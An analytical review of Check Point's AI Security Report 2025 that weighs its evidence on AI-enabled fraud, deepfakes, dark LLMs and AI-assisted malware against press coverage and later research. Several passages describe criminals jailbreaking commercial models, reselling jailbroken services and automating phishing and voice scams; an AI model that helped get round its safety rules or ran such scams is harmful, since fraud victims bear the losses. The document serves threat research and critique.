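# Check Point's AI Security Report 2025 and its assessment of AI-enabled threats

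## What the report is, what it draws on and how it was received

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) surveys how criminals and governments use artificial intelligence in cyber attacks, how attackers target AI systems themselves, and how employees leak company data through AI services. Its publisher, Check Point Software Technologies, is an Israeli-American company that sells security products to more than 100,000 organisations, by its own count. The company released the report, the first in a new annual series, on 30 April 2025 at the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry in San Francisco. Check Point Research, which wrote the report, is an in-house group led by Lotem Finkelstein that investigates attacks, software flaws and the infrastructure attackers use. The group's main publication is a broader yearly survey, most recently Check Point Research's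 *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026).

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from text to write and answer in ordinary language, such as the model behind ChatGPT. A prompt is what a user types or pastes into an AI service. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore the safety rules its developers built into it. Social engineering is deceiving people into handing over money, data or access. Phishing is social engineering through messages that appear to come from a trusted sender. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. Telemetry is the usage data that a security company's products collect from customers' networks and devices.

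The report has five chapters. After a one-page introduction, a chapter on threats fills more than thirty of the 57 numbered pages. It starts with the models criminals prefer, including "dark LLMs" (models or services that sellers advertise to criminals as free of safety rules). It then covers deepfakes and phishing, stolen AI accounts, jailbreaking, malware, and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data so that its output is wrong or harmful). The remaining chapters cover AI as a tool for security researchers, companies' use of AI, and Check Point's own products.

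### Four kinds of evidence

The report has no method section. The closest substitute is a paragraph in Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025), a web summary published the same day. It lists the sources as the dark web, the researchers' own use of AI, experts elsewhere in the company, and data from GenAI Protect, the Check Point product that monitors prompts sent from companies. The report also relies heavily on incidents that newspapers, police and other technology companies had already described. The authors do not say how many forums they read, how they chose the posts they reproduce, or how many customers each percentage is based on.

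The chapter on threats relies mostly on criminal forums and Telegram channels. About twenty of its 25 figures reproduce posts, advertisements or chats with sellers. Such material is good evidence of what people offer, what they charge and what they are curious about, but much weaker evidence that a product works or that anyone buys it. For example, the makers of Rhadamanthys, an infostealer (malware that collects passwords and other login data from an infected computer), advertised AI-powered text recognition. When Check Point's analysts examined version 0.7, they found the older sort of machine learning typical of ordinary character-recognition software. The chapter reports no such test for most of the other advertisements.

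*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) offers a comparison with Check Point's report as an example of systematic forum research. It draws on CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A search for AI-related words produced 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 dated from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, or later. Two researchers closely read 3,203 of these, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. A later sample extends the study to July 2026.

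Hughes and colleagues' experience with sampling is relevant to Check Point's method. They picked forum threads at random, by topic, and by having an LLM look for talk of "vibe coding", which means producing software by describing it to an AI. The LLM picked out 2,603 threads, under 3 per cent of the total. These were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant than the rest, but taken alone they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they included no examples of uses of AI that were far more common on the forums. The AI Security Report 2025 presents posts that support its points. That is a normal way to illustrate a report, but readers can't tell whether a given post is typical or an isolated case.

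Hughes and colleagues caution that security companies and the security press have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon" in their case studies, and that the companies seldom release their data. This description fits Check Point, though they do not name it.

Forum evidence can also understate the threat. Check Point Research wrote in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) that forum activity makes up most of the observable evidence and comes mainly from people whose use of AI is still unsophisticated. More capable attackers "leave far fewer traces in open forums". The digest's main example is VoidLink, a Linux malware framework with more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point's analysts first thought a team had built it over many months. In fact, one developer had built it with a commercial AI coding tool, reaching a first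 working version in about a week. The analysts learned this only because the developer had left internal planning files exposed.

Hughes and colleagues accept part of this. Their archive holds nothing from invite-only groups, and people may well keep useful techniques to themselves. But they argue that if AI were giving criminals large technical gains, a secondary market in tools and services would have grown up on the forums, and they could not find one. This argument is persuasive for methods that somebody can package and sell, but less so for a lone developer with nothing to advertise, as VoidLink's author seems to have been. The forum material in the 2025 report is therefore best read as evidence about ordinary criminals who trade on forums. It probably overstates how well their techniques work, and it largely misses the most skilled attackers.

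Telemetry avoids some of these problems because it records what people did rather than what they said they could do. ThreatCloud AI, Check Point's threat database, collects data from 150,000 connected networks. But those networks belong to Check Point's customers, who are not a random sample of companies. Some of the results also depend on automated judgements. Check Point reports that 1 in 80 prompts carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data, but its product classified the prompts, and the report gives no error rate for the classification. Even the one chart with raw counts, which shows weekly requests to the Chinese model DeepSeek, does not include the number of networks the requests came from.

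The incidents taken from other sources are the easiest part to check, because the authors link to those sources. They include an FBI warning about AI-assisted fraud, reports by Google and OpenAI on the misuse of their models, and newspaper accounts of deepfake scams. Each account is only as strong as the original investigation, and the retelling can introduce errors. The authors misspell the name of the engineering firm Arup, a victim in one of their main cases, and a highlighted quotation credits Google's model Gemini with a discovery that Google's analysts made. These errors are minor, but they are a reason to check the original sources for anything important.

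### The chapters on defence and on products

The group's own trials appear in the chapter on AI for researchers. In threat hunting, the search for traces of advanced attackers, the authors gave ChatGPT a list of suspicious web addresses, and it recognised one apparent jumble of letters as an imitation of Argentina's tax authority. They also had it extract technical details from their published analysis of a malicious program called SysJoker, and asked it who might be behind another such program. They call its answer imperfect but relatively accurate. On malware analysis, they cite work from 2024 in which researchers fed decompiled programs to an LLM, which could sometimes spot malicious code that few detection tools had flagged. They also sketch a workflow for finding vulnerabilities, in which an LLM downloads and unpacks a router's firmware, lists the programs exposed to the network and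 works out the protocol one of them uses. It then writes and keeps improving a tool for "fuzzing" that program, which means bombarding it with unexpected input until something breaks. The authors thought most of the technology for this already existed and that the bottleneck was joining the pieces reliably. Nearly all the chapter's evidence comes from single worked examples, which show that a task can be done but not how often the attempt fails. Their optimism about finding vulnerabilities has held up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that one AI system in the final of a US government competition found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted. The same system also found flaws that nobody had planted, and outside the competition Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped to identify a critical flaw in a database engine that many real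 systems run on.

The last chapter is three pages of sales material for GenAI Protect, ThreatCloud AI and Infinity AI Copilot, an assistant for people who administer Check Point systems. Check Point describes GenAI Protect's data protection as "groundbreaking" and, a few lines later, "revolutionary". GenAI Protect also supplied the leakage figures in the previous chapter. Check Point therefore measures the risk with the same product it sells as the remedy, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the figures.

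None of this makes the figures wrong. The AI Security Report 2025 is also more restrained in places than pure marketing would be. It describes AI-developed malware as still in its early stages, and it includes the deflating result on Rhadamanthys, which Check Point could have left out.

### Press coverage and later citations

The press release, available in full on KBI.Media as *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report* (2025), makes stronger claims than the report. It opens by claiming that AI impersonation "bypasses even the most sophisticated identity verification systems", whereas the report mostly describes criminals advertising that they can do this. It also adds a forecast by Finkelstein that "digital twins", AI replicas of a person's thought and behaviour, will arrive soon.

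The release also blurs a distinction that the report draws with some care, between retrieval poisoning and the manipulation of training data. In retrieval poisoning, people place false or harmful content online so that AI systems find it and repeat it in their answers. The report treats Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published some 3.6 million propaganda articles in 2024, as a case of this. According to research cited in the report, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives about 33 per cent of the time. The release presents Pravda as an example of training data manipulation, which is a different attack and calls for different defences.

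Most of the coverage followed the release. IT-Online (2025) reprinted it almost word for word, including a heading the company had accidentally repeated. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals lure LLMs to the dark side* shortened it, cutting the list of defensive measures and adding nothing. Watson's (2025) *AI security report warns of rising deepfakes & Dark LLM threat*, at SecurityBrief Asia, paraphrased the release and added the figures that 1 in 80 prompts was high-risk and a further 1 in 13 contained potentially sensitive content. Watson also strengthened the release's advice that defenders should assume attackers' campaigns involve AI, writing that they must presume this of "most" campaigns.

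Only CIO Dive (2025) clearly worked from the report itself. Its article omits the digital twins and the Pravda figure, leads with the two leakage figures, and quotes the passages on unapproved AI tools and on criminals' preference for ChatGPT. It is also the only one of the four to point out that the report's case for AI in defence includes the company's own platform. The article makes two small errors. It says that three risks to companies "topped the list", though the report does not rank them by importance. It also attributes a closing quotation about AI outpacing traditional security controls to the researchers, though the quotation comes from a post on the company's blog with the same title as the report, Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025).

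The figures each outlet reported therefore depended on which document its journalist used. Outlets that used the press release reported the Pravda figure, and the two that looked further also reported the leakage figures. None of the four tested a figure, asked how many prompts or companies it was based on, or quoted anyone from outside Check Point.

Researchers have paid the report little attention. The only academic or official citation that has come to light is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. In a table of cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues quote Check Point's sentence that criminals increasingly use AI to "create and optimize" the steps of a malware attack. They treat it as one indication that AI can meaningfully help attackers, but judge that AI is probably secondary to other factors in the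 overall trend. Their reference list marks the source with an asterisk as affiliated with industry. They also warn that threat-intelligence reports rarely allow anyone to say with confidence that AI caused a given rise in attacks. The quoted sentence is a generalisation, which Check Point follows with a forum post by someone using ChatGPT to improve a script for stealing passwords.

Hughes and colleagues, who write on the same subject, list 95 references but do not cite the report, and no detailed critique of it from outside the company has been found. Check Point Research published a second edition, *AI Security Report 2026*, on 14 July 2026, which argues that AI has gone from assisting attackers to running their operations.

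## Voice and video fraud in the Crosetto, Arup and Tbilisi cases

AI-driven social engineering takes up thirteen pages of the 2025 report, more than any other threat. Check Point Research uses a table to sort fakes by medium (text, audio or video) and by three methods of production. Criminals can prepare the material in advance, as with a recorded video. They can also talk to the victim themselves while software changes their voice or face in real time. In the fully autonomous method, an AI system holds the conversation and responds to whatever the victim says.

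| | Made in advance | In real time | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Prepared scripts or emails | Replies generated during the exchange | AI holds the whole conversation |
| Audio | Recorded impersonation | Live alteration of a caller's voice | AI conducts the telephone call |
| Video | Recorded deepfake | Live face-swapping | AI conducts the video call (not yet seen) |

*AI Security Report 2025* uses a red tick to mark each combination it considers "already available in markets and exploited in the wild". When Check Point Research reprinted the table in 2026, it described a looser test, writing that eight of the nine combinations had either appeared in a real incident or been on sale as a tool in criminal markets. The exception was fully autonomous, interactive video.

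The change from "and" to "or" means that a tick can rest on an advertisement alone, which is weak evidence that a product works. The 2025 report's main example of autonomous text is X137, a tool whose seller promised that it could hold many Telegram conversations at once. For autonomous audio, the report describes telephone services and a chat with someone selling one. It names no victims of X137 or the telephone services. A tick also doesn't show how often criminals use a method or how much they earn from it. For that, the report relies mainly on three cases, and in each the details differ from Check Point's account or leave the role of AI uncertain.

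### The imitation of Guido Crosetto

In early February 2025, fraudsters telephoned some of Italy's richest people in the name of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. Many of the calls followed the same pattern, according to la Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, from Holland to Hong Kong* (2025). A man calling himself Giovanni Montalbano, supposedly a ministry official, rang a company and tried to arrange an urgent call between its head and the minister. The false minister then said that kidnappers were holding Italian journalists in the Middle East. He said he needed private money to get around bureaucratic obstacles, and that the Bank of Italy would refund it within days. The story was plausible because the government had just secured the release of an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, from prison in Tehran.

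Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* states that the scammers reportedly used live voice technology on the minister's "affluent contacts", and that at least one victim who knew him sent a significant sum. Massimo Moratti, an oil magnate and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers totalling just under €1 million. But *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (D'Alessandro, 2025) reports that Crosetto said he did not know the businessman who had paid. A friend of Crosetto's was also targeted, but learned that the request was false when he rang Crosetto to ask why the minister's secretary had wanted a mobile number. Check Point may have confused Moratti with this friend.

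The evidence that AI produced the voice consists of statements by people close to the case. Crosetto said the fraudsters had cloned his voice and used it in at least one call, according to The Guardian's *AI phone scam targets Italian business leaders including Giorgio Armani* (2025), the source Check Point cites. Judicial sources in Milan also described the voice as AI-generated, the Italian news agency ANSA reported in *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025). Neither la Repubblica nor The Guardian mentions a recording of the call or a forensic test, so a skilled human mimic would also fit what they describe.

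It is even less certain that the technology worked live. D'Alessandro wrote that it was unclear whether the victims had heard a recorded message or a person speaking through a voice filter. Moratti believed he had spoken with the minister, and a recording could hardly keep up a conversation, so Check Point's version is a reasonable guess. However, the company dropped the word "reportedly" when it retold the story in its blog post *Real Enough to Fool You*, which describes a live call as fact.

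Moratti got most of his money back. At first la Repubblica thought recovery would be difficult, because the money had apparently moved on from the Netherlands to Hong Kong. Investigators then found it in the Netherlands, and Crosetto announced that the account was "completely frozen" (The News International, *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice*). By 20 February, €980,000 was on its way back to Italy and two Dutch account holders were under investigation, according to ANSA's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025). By then investigators had questioned everyone who had spoken to the false minister or his supposed staff, and Moratti was still the only person they knew to have paid. The AI Security Report, published more than two months later, mentions only the transfer.

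Most of the other attempts failed because secretaries refused to put the caller through to the company head. At the pharmaceutical company Menarini, an assistant became suspicious when "Montalbano" insisted on a return call that day and left a foreign number. The case is good evidence that a convincing voice can help a fraud succeed, but it also shows how hard it was to get the right person on the line.

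A later Italian fraud is stronger evidence of the danger of cloned voices. In February 2026 Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95 million abroad, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), citing Corriere della Sera. The bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent transfers. He then took a call from someone who sounded like a prominent lawyer he knew. Emails that appeared to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chairman believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the payments. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors had another €13 million seized in Portugal, but at least €36 million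 was converted into cryptocurrency and is still missing. The chairman knew the lawyer and recognised his voice, so the imitation had to be more convincing than the one used on Moratti, who by Crosetto's account was a stranger to the minister.

### Arup and live video

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about £20 million in early 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. The AI Security Report 2025 presents the case as its main example of damage from real-time video manipulation and says that criminals used deepfake technology to impersonate executives "during a live video call".

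Hong Kong police gave a different account in February 2024, before Arup's name became public. They believed the fraudsters had downloaded existing footage of the executives, used AI to add false voices and played the result in the meeting. The figures on the screen asked the employee for a self-introduction and gave instructions, but had no real exchange with the employee before the call ended. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million.

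By that account, the meeting was live but the video was prerecorded. The case therefore belongs with recorded deepfakes, an older and cheaper technique than live face-swapping. The difference affects how a company should defend itself, because an employee who interrupts with an unexpected question has a fair chance of exposing a recording, while a criminal using a live face-swap can reply.

Without the Arup case, the 2025 report has weaker evidence of live video fraud. In one of its other cases, an impostor used pornographic material and AI tools to pose as a porn star in live chats and coerced dozens of men into sexual crimes. In another, an engineer in the United States noticed that a job applicant was using a face swap in an online interview. Both cases support the tick in the table, but neither shows that live video could be used to steal millions from a company.

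The 2026 edition provides better evidence. It describes scam compounds in Southeast Asia that hire people as "AI models" to use face-swapping software during romance and investment scams. UNC1069, a group with links to North Korea, reportedly used deepfake video calls to steal login details from people who work in cryptocurrency. The same passage describes recorded deepfakes as a major concern of 2025 and places the move to live face-swapping in the following year. That sequence fits the police account of the Arup case better than Check Point's original classification does.

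### Tbilisi and the size of the losses

The Tbilisi operation is the report's example of recorded video. Fraudsters in the Georgian capital used deepfakes of British public figures, including the broadcaster Ben Fogle and the consumer-finance journalist Martin Lewis, to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. According to Check Point, more than 6,000 victims in the UK and Canada lost a total of $35 million.

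Those are totals for the whole operation. The AI Security Report 2025 takes them from a March 2025 Guardian article about a gang of call-centre scammers. In such a scheme, people leave a name and telephone number in response to an advertisement, and staff then persuade them to invest and keep investing. The report doesn't break the total down by how victims first came into contact with the gang. Some may never have seen a deepfake, and others might have responded to an ordinary advertisement with a photograph of Martin Lewis. The $35 million is best read as an upper limit on the losses that deepfake videos helped to cause in this case.

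Check Point's blog post omits this uncertainty and adds an error. It says deepfake videos cost victims more than $35 million in "just two high-profile cases", which it places in the UK and Canada. The post probably counts one operation with victims in two countries as two cases. Arup can't be the second case, because its loss of roughly $25 million would bring the total to about $60 million. Angelo's *Check Point warns* later repeats the "two" scams and the same sum in an interview with a Check Point vice president.

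The post also changes other details. The report prices recorded deepfake videos at a few hundred to several thousand dollars, but the post applies the starting price to live face-swapping software. The report says ten minutes of sample audio is enough to clone a voice, while the post says a tool can produce the clone in under ten minutes from a short sample. Each change makes the technology look cheaper or easier to use than it does in the report.

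Official figures don't yet show how much of the money lost to this kind of fraud is due to AI. The 2025 report gives no official total for losses. In the 2026 edition, Check Point Research write that the FBI attributes more than $250 million in losses to "voice-enabled fraud alone". They don't give the year, and the term could cover ordinary human callers as well as cloned voices. They also cite a European police operation against a network that used deepfakes of celebrities to advertise false investments and laundered more than €700 million. Like the Tbilisi figure, this sum covers all the money that passed through a criminal business, not only the part that deepfakes brought in.

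### AI telephone services

Criminals now sell software to replace human callers like those at the Tbilisi call centre. Most of the AI telephone systems that Check Point found on sale are used to steal one-time passwords, the short codes that banks send to confirm a login. The system calls a customer and follows a script to try to get the code. More advanced products can depart from the script when a victim says something unexpected. One seller told Check Point that the sellers write "a skeleton of a speech" to guide the AI, and that it can handle any topic, language or voice. The seller also provided sample conversations in Russian and Spanish.

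Such a system costs about $20,000 outright, including training and support, or about $500 plus $1.50 a minute. At the per-minute rate, 1,000 five-minute calls would cost $8,000 including the base fee, or $8 a call. Buying the system outright becomes cheaper after 13,000 minutes, or 2,600 such calls, if the purchase price covers all running costs.

These prices are not especially low. At $1.50 a minute, an hour of talk costs $90, far more than call-centre workers usually earn. But the buyer can make many calls at once, in languages that none of the gang speak, without recruiting anyone who might steal from them or talk to the police. Whether this is profitable depends on how many victims give in, and neither the seller nor Check Point gives a success rate. If each successful call brought in as much as the average victim lost in the Tbilisi scheme, two successes in 1,000 five-minute calls would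 cover the cost. But the Tbilisi victims dealt with human salespeople, and an automated call may well earn much less.

There is now better evidence that working services of this kind exist. The 2026 edition describes ATHR, a platform documented by researchers at another security company. Its voice agents pose as support staff for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Coinbase, and take people through a fake account-recovery call to obtain their passcodes. One operator can run several calls at once. The tick for autonomous audio is therefore better supported than it was in 2025, although this example also involves a narrow, scripted task.

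Sellers on forums also help customers fake identity checks, charging from about $70 for a simple AI-generated image to $500 for passing a bank's or crypto exchange's verification on the customer's behalf.

### The forecast of digital twins

At the report's launch, Lotem Finkelstein forecast digital twins, AI copies of a real person's mind and behaviour that would go well beyond any of these products. He said in a statement carried by IT-Online that they were "just around the corner". He gave no date, so the prediction cannot be said to have failed. But the 2026 edition appeared more than fourteen months later, and neither its introduction nor its chapter on digital identity describes a case of such a twin.

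The closest example in that chapter is an investment fraud that Check Point calls the "Truman Show" scam. Victims joined chat groups of roughly 90 members, almost all of whom were AI-generated personas posing as financial experts and satisfied investors. Other researchers tracked more than 23,000 domains that led people into groups where chatbots posed as financial advisers over a long period. These systems imitate human conversation, which supports the tick for autonomous text, but they play invented people rather than the copies of real people that Finkelstein predicted.

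The fraud at Fideuram needed a message in the chief executive's name, a familiar voice and some believable emails. It, too, did not require a digital twin that reproduced how either man thought. The prediction has not come true so far, perhaps because a short, urgent request is enough for the most profitable frauds and a faithful model of someone's mind would add little.

Check Point's other forecasts were more modest. In its blog post, the company predicted that AI agents would "soon" hold live video conversations with victims, but in July 2026 it had still not seen criminals use one. Ofir Israel, the vice president whom Angelo interviewed, said the greatest danger for 2026 was an AI agent that could sustain a full conversation, adjust its tone and deliver malware along with a deepfake. ATHR and the chatbot advisers can do the conversational part of this.

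### Recognising a fake and checking identity

Check Point argues that people can no longer "reliably distinguish" real voices from AI-generated ones. It cites *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, a study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid. In one task, participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. In a second task, they judged whether a voice was real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified the AI voices about 60 per cent of the time.

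The study supports the report's wording, but not the blog post's claim that real and artificial voices are "indistinguishable". Listeners did only slightly better in the second task than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Performance in a real fraud could easily be worse, because the participants knew that some of the voices were fake, while someone answering an urgent call from a superior usually has no such warning.

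People do no better with faces. In a study cited in the 2026 edition, ordinary viewers flagged about 30 per cent of AI-generated faces as fake. Trained "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, flagged 41 per cent. These results suggest that training staff to look for flaws in an image will not protect a company for long.

AI Security Report 2025 therefore advises people not to treat a familiar voice or face as sufficient proof of identity and to use "additional authentication measures", which it doesn't specify. The blog post recommends Check Point's own products as a way to block fake media files and phishing payloads, but the fraudsters spoke to Moratti by telephone rather than sending him a file. The 2026 edition is more specific and recommends secure digital credentials, stronger live checks and confirmation through "a separate, trusted channel".

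The Italian cases show that a separate channel helps only if the person who receives the request chooses it, for example by calling a number already on file. Crosetto's friend exposed the false secretary by calling the minister directly. The chairman of Fideuram received a WhatsApp message, a phone call and emails that agreed with one another, but the fraudsters controlled all three channels.

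## Criminal use of language models, from phishing to malware

### Phishing and invoice fraud

Phishing gangs often write in languages they know poorly, and clumsy wording can give their emails away. Check Point Research argued in the 2025 report that LLMs largely solve this problem for them by producing fluent text that suits the victim's language and culture. Its main example is a sextortion campaign, in which senders threaten to release compromising material about the recipient. Check Point's email filter blocked thousands of these messages. The senders used different wording in each one to warn that time was running out, such as "The hourglass is nearly empty for you".

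Most phishing emails carry a link or an attachment, which a filter can recognise when it reappears, even if the text around it changes. A sextortion email usually has neither, so the filter can check only the wording and the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. If thousands of emails share a sentence, a filter that has identified one can block the rest, but if every email is worded differently, it has to detect the threat from the meaning. Check Point did not explain how it knew that an LLM had reworded the emails, and simpler software that swaps phrases could produce similar variety. The filter also stopped the emails, so the campaign is better evidence of a harder detection problem than of successful fraud.

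Check Point Research's *CopyRh(ight)adamantys Campaign* (2024) describes one large phishing operation in more detail. From July 2024, the senders posed as lawyers for well-known companies and accused people of breaching copyright on their Facebook pages. A link to supposed removal instructions led to the Rhadamanthys infostealer. The analysts saw hundreds of emails in the names of dozens of companies, each from a different Gmail account and most in English or the recipient's own language. They suspected AI because of the scale and variety, but could not confirm it. One email to a target in Israel was in Korean, which suggests that nobody read it before it was sent and that the process was somehow automated, though not necessarily with an LLM. Check Point did not report how many people fell for either campaign, so neither shows whether better wording makes phishing more profitable.

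Sellers of criminal AI tools advertise more than text generation. GoMailPro, which costs $500 a month, added ChatGPT in 2023 to generate spam and phishing emails, and later offered to recover sending accounts that email providers had blocked. A criminal group called GXC Team advertised a "Business Invoice Swapper" for fraud through hijacked company mailboxes. It supposedly searches a mailbox for invoices, replaces the bank details with the criminals' own and sends out the altered versions. The victim may already be expecting the invoice, so the email needs little persuasive text. AI is more useful for finding the few valuable messages in a large mailbox, whose language the thief may not understand.

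The 2025 edition's evidence for these products was their advertisements. The 2026 edition describes a working service of the same kind, EvilTokens, which other researchers had documented. Its customers use fake login pages to steal access to email accounts. Language models then search each account for financial details and draft a fraudulent email in the owner's style. EvilTokens' operators have already got around the models' safety rules, so customers need no skill with AI.

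### WormGPT and the market for dark LLMs

WormGPT is the best-known of the dark LLMs. Check Point Research wrote in the 2025 report that its makers created it "by jailbreaking ChatGPT", but other accounts say the original WormGPT of 2023 ran on an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Check Point may have confused it with a later product that borrowed the name. The report illustrates the statement with an advertisement from Telegram and elsewhere reproduces a forum post entitled "Convert ChatGPT to WormGPT", so by then criminals were also using the name for a way of misusing ChatGPT.

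OpenAI can close the accounts behind a service that secretly passes its customers' requests to ChatGPT, but nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it. Check Point recognised that criminal services use both kinds of model, and buyers cannot easily tell which they are getting. The makers of Xanthorox, for example, claim to have an independent model, but Google found that the service relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Some products may not be AI services at all. Check Point suspected that HackerGPT Lite was a phishing site aimed at criminals.

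The 2025 report describes a "new wave" of dark LLMs evolving alongside mainstream models. Check Point Research had changed its view by the 2026 edition, according to which the market rose and then fell because users found the products technically weak and most of the remaining customers were low-skilled. WormGPT's reputation collapsed when a breach exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 of its customers. Many people were clearly willing to pay for such a service, but the number of customers is little evidence that it was useful to them. The decline fits the argument by Hughes and colleagues that large technical gains from AI would have produced a lasting trade in tools on the forums.

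Most attackers instead use ordinary commercial models and try to get around the safety rules. Criminals share methods for doing this on forums, and AI companies respond by blocking these methods and banning accounts. The 2025 report named ChatGPT as the most popular model among criminals, an assessment that has proved more accurate than the one about dark LLMs. It also called open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen a "key asset to crime". Forum users have since discussed running such models themselves more often, but those who tried complained of poor results and expensive hardware, and most went back to commercial services.

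Internal messages from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that had publicly listed more than 330 victims by May 2026, show that its members preferred Chinese commercial AI services because these refused fewer requests. They discussed running their own model on stolen data but admitted they did not know how. Their administrator built a management tool in three days with AI, and warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

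Criminals' preference for commercial models has created a market for stolen AI accounts, which let them avoid usage limits and hide behind someone else's name. Thieves mostly try passwords leaked from other websites, hoping people have reused them, but they also collect logins through phishing and infostealers. Many of the accounts are worth little, and the 2025 report reproduces a post giving away the details of 400 ChatGPT accounts. By 2026 the thefts had become larger and more deliberate. In a campaign called Bissa Scanner, attackers took logins for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally left exposed online.

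### FunkSec and Rhadamanthys

The 2025 report's main example of AI-made malware comes from FunkSec, a ransomware group. Ransomware groups encrypt victims' files and demand payment to unlock them, and many also steal the files and threaten to publish them. Check Point Research called FunkSec the leading ransomware group of December 2024 and wrote that it appeared to develop malware with AI. It added that FunkSec's leader had "publicly admitted" that AI powered at least 20 per cent of the group's operations.

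Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), published that January, is far more sceptical about the group. The December ranking was based on the more than 85 victims FunkSec listed on its own website. Much of the data the group published was recycled from earlier leaks by political hackers, and some of its ransom demands were as low as $10,000. One of its main promoters had asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. Check Point's analysts concluded that the victim count probably hid "a more modest reality", and they questioned ranking ransomware groups by their own claims. The AI Security Report repeats the ranking without mentioning these doubts.

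Bitdefender's *FunkSec* reports that FunkSec threatened organisations that other gangs had already attacked, so its own software probably hit far fewer than it claimed. The Record's *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware* reports that the group also added Recorded Future News and one of its reporters to its victim list after the outlet covered it, though it did not claim to have stolen anything from them. The Record had reported in January 2025 that the list included a travel booking firm, an energy management service and a seller of household appliances, none of which had publicly confirmed an attack.

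The dates make it unlikely that AI-written ransomware put FunkSec at the top of the December ranking. Zezula (2025), a malware researcher at the security company Gen, writes in *Decrypted* that the first victims appeared on the group's site on 4 December. Somebody uploaded an early piece of the source code to a public malware database on 15 December, and the first known sample of the finished program appeared on 31 December. Zezula assumes that the gang at first only stole data and added encryption later. The program may have existed for some time before the upload, but most of the December victims probably never encountered it.

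There is better evidence that FunkSec used AI to write its ransomware. The comments in the code were in perfect English, while the group's members wrote very basic English elsewhere, and new versions came out only days apart. The group linked the ransomware to AI in some of its messages, although a moderator on its forum dismissed this as nonsense. The leader's figure of 20 per cent is harder to interpret because nobody has defined what counts as an operation. Check Point presented it as "at least 20%", while Zezula wrote that AI contributed to "only about 20%" and that the group had used it for tools and phishing templates.

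FunkSec's ransomware was poorly made. Check Point Research found that the program repeated work several times for no apparent reason, and Zezula found that most samples failed to work. He counted 113 listed victims, the last on 15 March 2025, more than six weeks before the AI Security Report came out. Nobody has explained why the group stopped. In July 2025 Gen's Avast brand released a free tool for recovering files that FunkSec had encrypted. The case shows that AI can help beginners produce ransomware and attract attention, but it does not show that AI made them dangerous.

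The AI label on Rhadamanthys was misleading, but the malware was a real threat. Its new text-recognition component used older machine learning to search the pictures on an infected computer for the words that protect cryptocurrency wallets. Check Point Research found that it could read only common fonts and no handwriting, but that is enough to find a screenshot of a wallet phrase. The developer had a commercial reason to mention AI, since it made the product sound up to date. The same applies to other sellers in the report, such as Gabbers Shop, which claims to use AI to clean up databases of stolen passwords.

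### Google's study of Gemini

The 2025 report relies mainly on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) for its account of how state-backed hackers use AI. Google's analysts examined the prompts that known state-backed groups gave Gemini, and these are stronger evidence than forum posts. Check Point correctly reported that groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini throughout an attack, from researching targets to working inside a breached network.

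Check Point's AI Security Report 2025 left out Google's conclusion that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be." Google's analysts saw no sign of attackers developing new capabilities. The groups they studied mainly used Gemini for research, translation and fixing code. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. Russian groups made little use of it, mostly for coding tasks such as converting publicly available malware into another programming language. Gemini generally refused openly malicious requests, and the few users who tried published jailbreaks failed.

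Check Point's list of attack stages omits these limits, so it sounds more alarming than the study. A group that asks a chatbot to explain a known software flaw has used AI for "vulnerability research", but it may have learned nothing it couldn't have found with a search engine. Check Point also wrote that Iranian groups were "increasingly" using AI at all stages. In its section on Iran, Google described them as the heaviest users but did not report an increase.

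Google's study covers only its own model, so a group blocked by Gemini's safeguards could have used another, and Google has an interest in showing that those safeguards work. The findings also dated quickly. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to work more productively, but were also using new AI-enabled malware in active operations, including programs that change their behaviour while running. Google later identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Such an exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

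### From assistant to operator

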